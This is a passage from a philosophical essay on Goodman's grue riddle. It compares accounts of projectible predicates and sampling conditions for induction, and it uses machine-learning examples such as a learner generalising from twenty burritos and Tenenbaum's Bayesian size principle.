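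Scorzato makes the more damaging complaint that entrenchment does not even describe the habit correctly. It is unclear how to count past projections. For example, should each run of a home experiment repeated thousands of times a day count as much as an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that took twenty years to prepare? Even where the count is clear, it can favour the wrong theory. An old theory patched with many exceptions uses better entrenched predicates than a simple new theory that fits the same data, yet scientists often choose the new one. The predicate for a new mineral can inherit entrenchment from "mineral species", which was already available, but it is less obvious what parent predicate "quark" had when physicists first used it.

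A computer program could apply Goodman's rules roughly, by counting projections in scientific papers, and it would then reject "grue". These counts would help much less in choosing between two ordinary predicates. The teacher in the earlier example accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers from 3 to 19 are in the set" has four supporting cases. "All composite numbers are outside the set" has three (a composite number is a whole number above 1 that is not prime). The hypotheses conflict over 9, which is both odd and composite. Mathematicians have projected both predicates for centuries, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. Goodman called such hypotheses nonprojectible, and his rules don't settle whether 9 is in the set.

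The record of past projections also needs interpreting. All past uses of the word "green" occurred before *t*, so they are consistent with English speakers having meant grue by it. They count as projections of green only if something determines that the word's extension was that of green rather than grue.

### Lewis's natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) offered an account of what makes some predicates the right ones. He used "property" for any class of actual or merely possible things, however miscellaneous. There are so many such properties that any two things share infinitely many of them, as in Watanabe's theorem. But Lewis thought that a small minority are natural. Things resemble one another when they share natural properties, which also matter to what things can cause. The perfectly natural ones should be roughly the minimum needed to describe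 the world completely. Having unit electric charge was one of his examples, while being grue and being owned by Fred do not qualify.

Green probably isn't perfectly natural either, since Lewis doubted that colours are. He therefore needed naturalness to come in degrees. Green things resemble one another fairly well, and grue things do not, so green is more natural than grue, though less natural than charge.

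Lewis allowed several explanations of why some properties are natural. Perhaps things that share a natural property literally have a component in common, called a universal. Perhaps naturalness is a basic fact with no further explanation. A third possibility is to start from resemblance. Carnap's quasi-analysis showed that resemblance between pairs is not enough, so Lewis proposed a relation that holds among any number of things and includes a contrast: these things resemble one another and do not likewise resemble those. He could define the natural properties with this relation, although he thought the complexity was a "daunting price".

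Lewis used naturalness to solve a puzzle that Saul Kripke had raised about arithmetic. Quaddition is like addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 if either number exceeds a certain limit. If a student has never worked with numbers above the limit, her answers so far fit both operations, and the puzzle is what makes it true that she means addition by "+". Lewis answered that an interpretation should assign her the more natural meaning unless something counts against it. Neither operation is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an extra "or". She doesn't have to do anything special to mean addition, but if she decided to quadd, she would have to do something to show it.

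By the same principle, English speakers have a bias towards believing that things are green rather than grue. This fills the gap in Goodman's account, because past uses of "green" count as projections of green. But the principle is about what people believe and mean, so it leaves open whether their beliefs about future emeralds are reasonable.

Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* uses natural properties for many purposes, but the post *Naturalness and Projectibility* observes that Lewis never listed solving Goodman's riddle among them. The post suggests that he may have thought the solution was too obvious to mention, or that it fails. It could fail because in some possible worlds, predictions succeed only with predicates like "grue". If the natural properties are the same in every world, as Lewis held, then predictions that use natural predicates fail in those worlds.

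*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes a view that would connect naturalness with good prediction. It suggests that it would not be absurd to attribute to Lewis the idea that someone may reasonably project a suitable natural property without first having evidence that it is projectible, as long as she has no evidence that it isn't. A gemologist could then reasonably project green without first proving that it is natural, even if she had never heard of natural properties. But this does not help her if she meets a grue speaker who claims to be equally reasonable in projecting grue, since she cannot check which of them is right.

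A learner would have this difficulty from the start, because nobody can give it a list of the natural properties. Lewis expected physics to discover the perfectly natural ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, we should not hope to list them until physicists have the kind of final theory many of them are aiming for. But physicists choose their theories by induction, which is the circle that troubled Titelbaum's Pedro. Olson, in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, argues that any view on which things are similar because they share properties leaves us unable to answer a defender of grue, who will say that grue stones share a property too. Lewis could reply that the defender is wrong about which properties are natural, and he might be correct, but that would not give the defender a reason to change their mind.

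A learner would not learn much about burritos even from the complete list. The files in Taylor's example record the exact position of every atom, which may be close to a description in perfectly natural terms. Definitions of "burrito" and "burrito with raised radioactive carbon" in those terms would both be enormously long, and the difference in naturalness between them might be small compared with the length of either.

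### Boyd's clusters

Another account, by Richard Boyd, is strongest on everyday kinds. Biologists cannot define a dog by one property that all and only dogs have, but dogs share many properties that tend to occur together. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues for treating many such clusters, including social kinds, on the model of natural kinds when they matter to explanation or induction. The properties in these clusters occur together because causes keep them together, not by coincidence. Boyd calls such clusters "homeostatic", after the way a living body keeps its temperature steady.

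*Induction and Natural Kinds* discusses Hilary Kornblith's version (1993), in which a kind's properties maintain and reinforce one another even when the environment changes. Kornblith concluded that we can reliably infer some of these properties from others. If an animal has a dog's head and paws, it very probably has a dog's heart too, because the same genes and growth process produce all three.

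Grue fails this test. Emerald is the mineral beryl, coloured green by traces of chromium or vanadium. As far as we know, nothing in its chemistry connects a stone's colour with when someone first examines it. Green emeralds therefore form a causal cluster, unlike a mixture of green stones examined early and blue ones left until later.

Boyd's account also suggests why safety matters to the burrito maker and radioactive carbon doesn't. Cooks who poison their customers lose them, so the practice of making burritos keeps poison out. In Armstrong's example, nothing in that practice kept the level of radioactive carbon high, and cooks would have gone on making burritos the same way when it fell. A learner that knew this history could tell which shared features to preserve. But twenty records of atomic positions don't include the history, so somebody would have to supply it.

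The learner could discover some of the causes by experiment, changing one feature at a time or moving its work to another kitchen to see which features still occur together. This would be better than only studying the twenty examples, and it would separate many accidental features from the others. But it would not settle the original riddle, because knowing which properties are held together by causes depends on earlier inductions, as with the microstructure of emeralds.

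### Gärdenfors's convex regions

In 1990 Gärdenfors proposed a test that requires no knowledge of causes. It places each thing in a conceptual space, whose axes are qualities such as hue, weight or time. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a line between points on opposite sides passes through the hole. As Scorzato describes the proposal, natural properties form convex regions, and these properties are the ones we may project.

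To see how grue fails, suppose that every stone is green or blue, with the border at a wavelength of 490 nanometres. One axis gives the wavelength and the other gives the time at which someone first examines the stone. Green is everything on one side of the border, whatever the date, and this region is convex. For grue, take two stones:

- A stone of 500 nanometres, first examined three years before *t*, is green and therefore grue.
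- A stone of 460 nanometres, first examined one year after *t*, is blue and also grue.
- The point halfway between them is a stone of 480 nanometres, first examined one year before *t*. It is blue, and a blue stone examined before *t* is bleen.

The line between two grue stones therefore leaves the grue region, and grue is not convex.

A grue speaker can draw the space differently, with an axis that shows the ordinary wavelength for stones first examined before *t* and 980 minus the wavelength for all others. This reflects the later stones across the border at 490, so everything grue lies on one side of it and forms a convex region. A green stone of 500 nanometres first examined three years before *t* is at 500 on her axis, and a green stone of 520 first examined one year after *t* is at 460. The point halfway between them is at 480, one year before *t*, which represents a blue stone. Green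 is therefore not convex on these axes.

The test therefore depends on language unless there is a reason to prefer the ordinary axes. Gärdenfors can appeal to human perception, since people see hue directly and don't see grue that way. Quine's innate sense of similarity would serve the same purpose. Either appeal explains why people find green natural, but a machine doesn't automatically have human perception.

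Convexity can still help a learner that already has its axes. For the two burritos with equal amounts of beans and rice, setting a separate range for each measurement gave a different result when the learner recorded the total and the difference instead of the two amounts. The narrowest convex region around the two burritos is the same either way, because this change of measurements keeps straight lines straight. That region contains only burritos with equal amounts of beans and rice. Other changes of scale, such as recording logarithms, can bend straight lines and so change which regions are convex.

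Even on the ordinary axes, convexity excludes too little. "Green and examined before *t*" is convex, and the narrowest convex region around the gemologist's examples contains no stone examined later. A gradual version of grue can also be convex. Suppose all her emeralds had wavelengths between 515 and 525 nanometres and she examined them in the ten years before *t*. A band 20 nanometres wide, centred on 525 at the start of those years and moving down one nanometre a year, is convex and covers all her examples. Fifty years after *t*, it is centred on 465 and contains only blue stones.

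Gärdenfors later divided the space into separate domains, with a natural property lying within one of them. This would exclude this drifting band, because colour and time would belong to different domains. But then we need to know why hue forms a domain and the grue speaker's axis doesn't. Scorzato adds that convexity is also too strict, because physicists rely on concepts that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and the choice of distances for these is too arbitrary for a test of convexity to be informative.

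### Scorzato's measurements

Scorzato keeps convexity but applies it only to the small range of error around each direct measurement. He assumes that a single direct measurement always gives a central value and one convex range that contains it. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 degrees, but a single reading cannot be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Someone who reports that must have combined several readings or inferred the result from other measurements.

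Suppose a gemologist first examines a stone very close to *t*. Her colorimeter, an instrument for measuring colour, reads 520 ± 5 nanometres, so the stone is certainly green. Her clock is accurate to a minute, so she cannot tell whether she examined it before or after *t*. In ordinary terms, her result is one small box on a chart, spanning a range of wavelengths and a range of times. In Goodman's terms, the stone is grue if she examined it before *t* and bleen if she examined it after. On a chart of time against grue and bleen, the box splits into two pieces in opposite corners.

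She could cover both pieces with one larger box, but this would also allow for a blue stone, which her colorimeter had ruled out. Or she could keep only one piece and claim to know more about the time than her clock showed. Either change makes the report less accurate. Many measurable quantities jump, so grue's sudden change at *t* is not the whole problem. Scorzato says that measuring such a quantity directly gives one wide range, not two separate ones.

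An objector may imagine a grue detector, a device that displays "grue" or "bleen" as directly as a colorimeter displays a wavelength. Scorzato considers two ways to build one. The first is a fake that converts readings from a hidden colorimeter and clock. Its errors would still split near *t*, and its owner could hide this only by reporting a range that was too wide or too narrow. The second responds to grue itself. It would be easy to build if the wider range were acceptable, but matching the accuracy of ordinary instruments would require new laws of electrodynamics and a new measurable quantity. The grue theorist would also have to keep the old quantities, because some objects stay green across *t* and her theory has to describe them as accurately as ours does. Her theory therefore needs at least one extra symbol. Our freedom to choose a language's basic words does not extend to what our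 instruments measure directly.

The extra symbol matters because Scorzato combines the criterion with a measure of simplicity. He represents a scientific model by its assumptions, the results that follow from them, and a list of the basic quantities it treats as directly measurable, each with a stated precision. Two formulations are equivalent if they are logically equivalent and their measurable quantities correspond, with the same outcomes and the same precision. The complexity of a model *M* is then

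*C*(*M*) = the length of the shortest set of assumptions in any equivalent formulation of *M*

Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure in computer science, is also a shortest length, but it requires fixing a language first. Scorzato allows any language, as long as translation into it preserves the measurements. This requirement blocks the trick that reduced every theory to "Ξ = 0", because a reading of Ξ with a single error range may not correspond to convex ranges in the original quantities. A theory with only Ξ in it is therefore not, in general, a shorter statement of the original theory. One model is better than another if it is no more complex and no less accurate, and is either clearly simpler or clearly more accurate. By this rule the green model is better than the grue one, since it is shorter and equally accurate.

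Scorzato gives an example from outside physics, a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its defenders must assume that people rarely lie, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. They can hide the exception by calling everyone else "Ξ-people" and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But they would gain simplicity only if they used the term throughout history and the other sciences. Every survey would then have to record whether each person claimed to have lived in Bielefeld, and existing surveys did not. Grue has a similar practical problem long after *t*. If a jeweller finds a drawer of emeralds with no record of when they were first examined, she can see that they are green but cannot tell whether they are grue or bleen.

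Goodman's predicate that switches at marble 100 is a harder case, because if the marbles are clearly numbered, everyone can tell which one is marble 100, and there is no range of error to split. Scorzato could answer that people lose labels or fail to record them. That may be enough in practice, but then the difference between red and S depends on how well people keep records.

The proposal also assumes that some quantities are directly measurable. Scorzato acknowledges that the list of basic quantities is one of the model's assumptions, and that scientists can test it only together with all the others. His account of distance makes this assumption less arbitrary than Gärdenfors's choice of axes. Two readings are close if an instrument could easily give one when the other was correct. On a digital display, 7 is close to 6 and 8, but if someone copies the number by hand, 7 may also be close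 to 1. A machine could learn such distances by repeating measurements and noting which readings it confuses.

But it would still have to assume that its instruments will work the same way after *t*, which no test before *t* can establish. Scorzato would not count this as an objection, because he wants to describe how scientists choose theories and does not claim that their choices must succeed. He invites critics to find a theory that scientists agree in rejecting but his rule would keep, or one that they agree in keeping but his rule would reject, and he knows of none. This supports his rule less than it may seem to, since most of the cases he cites come from his own papers. Nobody can search every possible formulation of a theory for the shortest, so he estimates complexity from the formulations scientists already use.

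A learner could use the criterion to avoid predicates whose values its sensors cannot read directly, which would exclude grue near *t*. The criterion helps much less with choosing among ordinary features. Carbon levels, weight and the amount of poison all have single error ranges, so a burrito maker that can measure all of them still has to find out which ones its users care about.

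## Does it matter how the examples were collected?

Entrenchment, naturalness, convexity and measurement are all attempts to find something wrong with "grue" itself. Another group of philosophers thinks that any predicate can be projected in the right circumstances, and that the trouble lies in how the gemologist came by her stones. Whether a stone is grue depends on whether it is in her sample, and whether it is green does not. Statisticians already guard against this sort of dependence when they check that a survey reached a fair sample, or that an instrument did not alter what it measured. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, an annotated list of his own work, describes much of the grue problem as a case of confounding and bias, two well-known difficulties in data analysis. (A confounding factor is one that produces a pattern in the data which the researcher credits to something else.)

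If this is right, a learner needs to know how someone chose its examples as well as what they are like.

### Random samples

T. E. Wilkerson made an early proposal of this kind in a two-page note in 1973. He pointed out that the date in Goodman's definition only separates the emeralds in the sample from the rest, so "grue" might as well mean "green and in the sample, or blue and not in the sample". If all emeralds are in fact green, an emerald is grue exactly when it is in the sample. Nobody would infer from a sample that the emeralds outside it are in it too. But Wilkerson did not explain what it means for one fact to depend on another.

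John Moreland gave a more exact condition in 1976. By a standard textbook definition, a sample is random if the method of drawing it was equally likely to produce any other sample of the same size. Almost no real method achieves this, so Moreland settled for less. In modern notation, a sample from a population of *F*s is random with respect to a property *G* if

Cr(*a* is in the sample | *a* is *F*) = Cr(*a* is in the sample | *a* is *F* and *G*)

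Here Cr is someone's degree of belief, and the vertical bar means "given that". For the gemologist, learning that an emerald is green must not change how likely she thinks it is to be in her sample.

Suppose she will draw ten of a hundred emeralds by lot. She is 90 per cent confident that all hundred are green and 10 per cent confident that all hundred are blue. Any given emerald has a probability of 0.1 of being in the sample, and this stays at 0.1 if she learns that it is green. If she learns instead that it is grue, then it is either green and in the sample, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or blue and outside the sample, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. These two cases were equally likely, so the probability that it is in the sample rises to 0.5, and "grue" fails the condition that "green" meets.

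This result depends on her starting opinion. If she had thought the two colours equally likely, the same calculation would have given 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1, and "grue" would also have met the condition.

Neth's *Random Emeralds* uses a stronger condition that removes this gap. Learning exactly which emeralds are green must not change her beliefs about the order in which she will examine them. "Grue" fails the equivalent condition even if she starts at 50 per cent. If she learned that exactly ten of the hundred were grue, and which ten, she could work out that every emerald was green and that those ten were her sample.

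Neth proves that if the sampling is random and colour meets this condition, all orders of a given number of green and blue stones are equally likely. "All emeralds are grue" requires one particular order, with all the green stones before *t* and all the blue ones after it. Suppose the sample is twenty emeralds, five of them examined before *t*. Five green stones and fifteen blue ones can come in 15,504 different orders, so the grue hypothesis can have a prior probability of at most 1 in 15,504. The condition puts no limit on the probability of "all emeralds are green". This gives a Bayesian a reason for the unequal priors needed to prefer green.

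A grue speaker might run the same argument with "grue" and "bleen" in place of "green" and "blue". For two emeralds, one examined before *t* and one after, her version requires "grue, then bleen" to be as likely as "bleen, then grue". This means that two green stones must be as likely as two blue ones. Random sampling doesn't imply this, since someone can draw two stones by lot while thinking that emeralds are probably blue. So the argument does not work equally well in both languages.

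Neth admits that the independence of colour and order is a substantive belief about the world, and leaves open what justifies it. The belief can also be false. If green emeralds were lighter than blue ones and tended to lie nearer the surface, miners would dig up the green ones first, and a gemologist who knew this might reasonably expect later stones to be blue. Moreland accepted that his own condition has the same consequence, and that it would be rational to project "grue" rather than "green" given different beliefs about the sample.

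### Jackson's lobsters

Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters has seen only red ones. She should not conclude that all lobsters are red, because cooking turned those lobsters red. In 1975 Frank Jackson used this case to argue that "all *F*s that are *H* are *G*" does not support "all *F*s are *G*" if we know that those *F*s would not have been *G* if they had not been *H*.

With the lobsters, *H* is "cooked" and *G* is "red". They would not have been red if nobody had cooked them, so their colour is no evidence about lobsters in the sea. With the emeralds, *H* is "examined before *t*". Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, contrasts green with grue using counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. If nobody had examined this green emerald, it would still have been green but would not have been grue, since an unexamined stone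 has to be blue to be grue.

Jackson's condition therefore treats "grue" as one more confounded result and needs no list of good predicates. It also covers more than Wilkerson's note, because *H* can be any feature the examples share, such as being cooked.

Jackson's test misses a familiar fault, which is choosing examples because they have the property in question. If a collector keeps only green stones, each stone in her box would still have been green had she left it in the ground. The stones therefore pass Jackson's test, though they are no evidence about the stones she left behind. They fail Moreland's condition, because a green stone is more likely to be in the box than a stone of unknown colour.

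### Emeroses and listed stones

Jackson's condition faced an earlier problem from another invented word, **emerose**. An emerose is either an emerald that someone has observed or a rose that nobody has observed. Donald Davidson discussed emeroses in a 1966 paper. The gemologist's thousand green emeralds are also a thousand green emeroses, but she should not infer that all emeroses are green, because the remaining ones are roses. Jackson's condition allows the inference, since each of the thousand would still have been green if nobody had observed it. In "all emeroses are green", the contrived predicate is in the subject, and "green" is an ordinary predicate.

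Jackson and Pargetter (1980), in *Confirmation and the Nomological*, therefore revised the condition to require a reasonable belief that the examples would still have been both *F* and *G* without *H*. An emerald that nobody had observed would not have been an emerose, so the inference fails.

Peter Godfrey-Smith got around the revision by redefining "emerose" to apply to all emeralds and to unobserved roses. An emerald is then an emerose whether or not anyone observes it, so the inference to green roses meets the condition again. He proposed instead that an inference fails if the sampled *F*s are *G* because of some further property that other *F*s lack. The gemologist's stones are green because they are emeralds, and the roses are not emeralds.

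Warren thinks this proposal forbids too much. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen many crows, all of them black. They are black because they are rich in the pigment melanin, which albino crows lack. By Godfrey-Smith's rule, her evidence would give no support to "all crows are black". She would be wrong about the albinos, but she seems to have reasoned well, and a good inductive argument can have a false conclusion.

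Israel Scheffler offers a different sort of predicate. The sampled emeralds are named *e*₁ to *e*₉₉₉, and a stone is **list-grue** if it is green and one of those 999, or blue and not one of them. The definition does not mention sampling. If nobody had sampled *e*₇, it would still have been *e*₇ and green, and therefore list-grue. Letting *H* be "one of the 999" does not help either, because *e*₇ could not have failed to be itself. Goodman's predicate that switches at marble 100 works similarly.

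Freitag answers this case in *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox*. He starts with someone who has drawn ninety-nine of the hundred balls in an urn, found them all to be plastic, and knows that the last one is wooden. She reasons that since all ninety-nine are plastic, they are all "plastic or blue", so the last ball is probably "plastic or blue" too. Since it is not plastic, she concludes that it must be blue. The same argument would show that it is radioactive, or that the Queen will kiss it.

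According to Freitag, she goes wrong because she believes the balls are "plastic or blue" only because she believes they are plastic, and she already knows that "plastic" does not extend to the last ball. If she had seen that the ninety-nine were blue, she could properly have inferred that the last one was "plastic or blue". The predicate is the same in both cases, but her reason for applying it differs. The gemologist likewise believes that her stones are list-grue partly because she believes they are on the list, and she knows that no other stone is. Ordinary grue fails for the same reason, with "in the sample" in place of "on the list". But this rule concerns the predicate she projects, so it does not clearly block the inference about emeroses, where she has seen that the stones are green.

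In 2023 Warren combined several of these ideas into one set of requirements:

- The sample is large enough.
- Sampling and observing the *F*s does not change which things are *F* or which of them are *G*.
- The same method of sampling could have reached any *F*, in circumstances otherwise as close as possible to the actual ones.
- Nothing else we know suggests that the unsampled *F*s differ from the sampled ones.
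- The evidence does not rest on an inference that we already know to fail.

The third requirement excludes the collector who keeps only green stones. It also stops a geologist who digs only in North America from concluding that all emeralds are in North America.

| Version | Grue | Observed emeralds or unobserved roses | All emeralds or unobserved roses | List-grue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | stopped | allowed | allowed | allowed |
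| Jackson and Pargetter | stopped | stopped | allowed | allowed |
| Godfrey-Smith | stopped | stopped | stopped | disputed |
| Freitag | stopped | unclear | unclear | stopped |
| Warren | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |

The disputed entry depends on whether being one of those 999 stones counts as a property. Warren's set of requirements does best in this table, but he chose them with these cases in mind, and he accepts that someone may devise a new case they don't rule out.

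### Counterfactual symmetry

Goodman defeated the ban on predicates that mention times by showing that a grue speaker could apply it to "green". Several critics have tried a similar argument against Jackson. A grue speaker may hold that if nobody had examined this emerald, it would have been blue, and so still grue but not green. On that view, Jackson's condition favours "grue". Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that any defence of our counterfactuals against the grue speaker's assumes what it is supposed to prove.

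Some versions of the strategy can accept this. Samir Okasha's version requires only that a person believe the relevant counterfactuals, so someone with the opposite beliefs would be justified in projecting "grue". A stronger version would need an answer to Roskies.

Warren replies that the parallel with "bleen" is misleading. Everyone agrees that "green" can be defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen", but this fact about words doesn't settle whether an emerald would have been blue if nobody had looked at it. People who grew up with "grue" as a basic word could describe emeralds exactly as we do and translate our counterfactuals into their own vocabulary. To hold the mirror-image counterfactuals, they would also have to believe that leaving an emerald unexamined would have made it a different colour. Physics, chemistry and optics give strong reasons to reject that belief, and scientists found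 those reasons largely by looking for good explanations, not by counting green emeralds.

Christopher Dorst has pressed the objection without relying on any disagreement about physics. On the usual theory, the counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" is true if B holds in the possible situations that are most similar to the actual one among those where A holds. We think that a situation where the emerald is unexamined and green is more similar to the actual one than a situation where it is unexamined and blue. A grue speaker, who thinks that grue things look alike, may think the opposite.

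Warren answers that someone who judged similarity so differently would no longer mean what we mean by "similar" or "would have". He also describes what happens if such people make predictions. Suppose *t* is the start of 2020. They infer that every emerald is grue, and in 2021 they dig up a new one. Since nobody examined it before *t*, they conclude that it is blue, but when they look at it, they see that it is green. They cannot deny this, because they are assumed to agree with us about all the physical facts.

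This is a good practical reason not to adopt their way of speaking after *t*, but the gemologist has to choose before *t*, when nobody has yet seen the prediction fail. Warren's argument depends more on his other reply, which grounds the preference for green in a background theory of nature. He concedes that this theory eventually needs its own justification. Titelbaum's Pedro starts without such a theory, so he could not use Jackson's condition until he had found one. It would be unfair to count that against Jackson, though, since working scientists do start with one.

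### Twenty burritos from one kitchen

A designer teaching a machine about burritos also has background knowledge, so Jackson's condition may help her check a training set. Suppose all twenty examples came from one kitchen, in the year when a burst of gamma rays had raised the level of radioactive carbon in food. The new burrito will be made later, in a different kitchen. *H* should be a feature that the examples have and the new case will lack, so she has at least two tests to run, one for the kitchen and one for the year.

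A particular burrito arguably couldn't have come from a different kitchen, because it would then have been a different burrito. The designer can avoid this problem by imagining that she had placed the same twenty orders elsewhere.

| Feature that all twenty share | Would they have had it if she had ordered from another kitchen that year? | Would they have had it if she had ordered from the same kitchen in another year? |
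|---|---|---|
| A tortilla round the filling | yes | yes |
| No poison | yes | yes |
| The owner's smoked chilli | no | yes |
| Raised radioactive carbon | yes | no |

The examples share the chilli because of the kitchen chosen and the carbon because of the year chosen. A designer who considered only the kitchen would have taken the carbon to be a feature of burritos in general.

To fill in the table she needed three things that are not in the twenty records. She had to consider that the year might matter, although nothing about the burritos suggested it. She had to know what other kitchens put in their food and what happens to carbon when radiation fades. She also had to know what a burrito is. If *H* is "wrapped in a tortilla", for example, then without *H* the twenty fillings would still have been free of poison, but they would not have been burritos. Jackson and Pargetter's revision accounts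 for this by requiring that the examples would still have been *F* without *H*, but only someone who already has the concept of a burrito can say whether they would have been.

The test is therefore more useful to the designer than to the machine, because she can use it to find out that a training set is narrow and then collect a better one. Suppose that three kitchens in ten use smoked chilli in everything and the others never use it. If she buys twenty burritos from one kitchen chosen at random, there is a 30 per cent chance that all of them contain smoked chilli, the same chance as if she had bought only one. If she buys one from each of twenty kitchens chosen at random from a large number, the chance is 0.3^20, or about 1 in 29 billion.

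Buying from twenty kitchens would not vary the carbon, which was the same everywhere that year. She could also vary the year, and some training methods rely on varying conditions in this way, but she cannot buy a burrito from next year. Warren's third requirement has a similar difficulty. Before *t*, the gemologist could have dug up an emerald that in fact stays in the ground until later, but no method of collecting examples this year could have included a burrito that nobody has made yet. Warren suggests that when we draw conclusions about distant times, we usually rely partly on explanations, such as what cooks do and why. He also suggests that ordinary differences of time and place may count as other uses of the same method. The second suggestion makes the requirement easier to meet, but someone has to decide which differences are ordinary.

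Suppose the designer began with a hundred burritos, tested them, and threw away the eighty that contained poison. The remaining twenty are all safe because she selected them. A statistician should refuse to infer from them that burritos are generally safe, and Moreland's condition supports the refusal, since a safe burrito was more likely than a poisoned one to end up in the sample. But the machine should certainly make a safe burrito, because she selected for safety. The smoked chilli is also there because of a choice she made, but she did not care about it. A machine learning from positive examples therefore needs information about why they were chosen. Some Bayesian models of learning assume that the teacher drew them from the concept.

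## How do people settle on a kind from a few examples?

A teacher who gives 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples has presumably picked them from the set she has in mind. If that set were all the odd numbers up to 100, it would be a surprising coincidence that none of the four was above 19. A listener who notices this has a reason to prefer a narrower concept, even though "all odd numbers" fits all four examples. Around 2000, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and his colleagues built a Bayesian theory of generalisation on this kind of reasoning. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) tested the theory on people learning new words.

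### The size principle

The learner starts with a hypothesis class and gives each hypothesis *h* a prior probability. After seeing the examples *X*, it updates these probabilities by Bayes's theorem. To judge a new case *y*, it adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include *y*:

P(*y* is in the concept | *X*) = the sum of P(*h* | *X*) over every *h* that contains *y*

So the learner can be fairly sure about a case without having decided which concept is right.

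The theory's distinctive assumption is about how the examples arose. If the teacher picks each one at random from a concept with *m* members, any particular member has a probability of 1/*m* of being picked. For *k* independent picks the likelihood is

P(*X* | *h*) = (1/*m*)^*k* if *h* contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise

Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Smaller concepts have higher likelihoods, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. For the teacher's four numbers, with 1 to 100 as the range, it gives these results:

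| Concept | Members | Likelihood relative to "odd from 3 to 19" |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | about 1/950 |
| Odd up to 28, even above it | 50 | about 1/950 |
| Odd from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | about 2.7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | about 26 |

"Odd from 3 to 19" has a likelihood (50/9)^4, or about 950, times that of "all odd numbers". Compared with "odd from 3 to 19", the likelihood is (9/7)^4 times higher for the primes in that range and (9/4)^4 times higher for the bare list of examples, which has the highest likelihood of all. Leaving out a number for no reason also raises the likelihood, since "odd from 3 to 19 except 9" has 1.6 times the likelihood of the plain version. Only the prior counts against such concepts. The numerical analogue of grue has exactly as many members as "all odd numbers", so the size principle cannot separate the two.

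Suppose a learner starts out thinking "all odd numbers" ten times as probable as "odd from 3 to 19", fifty times as probable as "primes from 3 to 19" and a thousand times as probable as the bare list. If these are the only hypotheses it considers, their probabilities change as follows:

| Concept | Before any example | After 3 | After 3, 5, 13 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 89.2% | 58.4% | 0.6% |
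| Odd from 3 to 19 | 8.9% | 32.5% | 55.1% |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 30.1% |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

After one example, the learner gives 21 a 58 per cent chance of being in the set. After four, it has almost ruled 21 out, although all four examples are consistent with 21 being in the set. If the teacher gave four more examples and they all came from the same four numbers, the set containing only those numbers would become the most probable concept. That seems right, because a teacher with a larger set in mind would probably have picked a different number by then.

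Arbital's conservative concept was narrow because Yudkowsky asked for narrowness. Here the narrowness comes from the learner's belief about the teacher, and it disappears if that belief changes. If someone who did not know the concept had picked the four numbers, and the teacher had only confirmed that they belonged, every concept containing all four would have a likelihood of 1, and the learner would still be 89 per cent sure that the set was all the odd numbers.

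A false belief about how the examples were sampled can make someone nearly certain of the wrong kind. Suppose people will have examined a tenth of all green emeralds by *t*. The kind "green and examined before *t*" then has a tenth as many members as "green", so if the gemologist treats her thousand stones as random picks from the whole kind, its likelihood is 10^1000 times as high. She would be practically certain that the kind excludes all later stones. But she could not have picked a later stone, whatever the kind was. Once she allows for that, the likelihoods are equal again and she can choose between the kinds only by her priors, as in Sober's example.

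With continuous quantities, the size of a hypothesis is its length on some scale, so it depends on which scale is used, as in the plumber's problem. Suppose an apprentice sees only pipes with a radius below half a centimetre, and wonders whether the kind is "up to half a centimetre" or "up to one centimetre". Each example favours the narrower hypothesis by 2 to 1 if he measures size by radius, but by 16 to 1 if he measures it by flow.

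### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 students to help Mr Frog, a puppet who spoke another language, pick out the objects he wanted. A student might see a photograph of a Dalmatian labelled "fep" and then look for the other feps among 24 photographs. These included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals and sixteen vegetables and vehicles. Other trials showed three labelled examples instead of one, and similar trials used green peppers and yellow trucks.

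On average across the animals, vegetables and vehicles, students who had seen one example chose 96 per cent of the things of the same narrow type (the other Dalmatians), 76 per cent of those of the same everyday type (the other dogs) and 9 per cent of those that matched only more broadly (the other animals). After three examples of the narrow type, the figures were 95, 16 and 1 per cent. After three different examples of the everyday type (three different dogs), students chose more of the everyday matches, 91 per cent, but only 4 per cent of the broader ones. After three examples that matched only more broadly (three different animals), they chose 87 per cent of the broader matches.

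The drop from 76 to 16 per cent is the most informative result. The second and third Dalmatians rule out no further meanings, since "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" fit all three examples. A learner that only eliminates hypotheses should therefore answer the same way after three Dalmatians as after one. The cautious learner that accepts only the closure would choose only Dalmatians both times. The size principle explains why the students' answers changed, because three Dalmatians in a row would be a coincidence if "fep" meant any dog. If there were ten dogs for every Dalmatian, one example would favour the narrower meaning by 10 to 1 and three would favour it by 1,000 to 1. Three- and four-year-olds who played the game with real toys showed a similar but less sharp pattern.

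The model's hypotheses came from the students' own judgements of similarity. After the word game, the students rated how alike pairs of the objects were, on a scale from 1 to 9. A computer used the average ratings to group the objects into a tree of clusters, and each cluster served as one hypothesis. The experimenters had told the students to base their ratings on whatever had mattered to them in the word game, so the ratings are less independent of the game. The experiment is good evidence about how people choose among kinds they already recognise, but it takes their judgements of similarity as given, and Goodman wanted to know what those judgements rest on.

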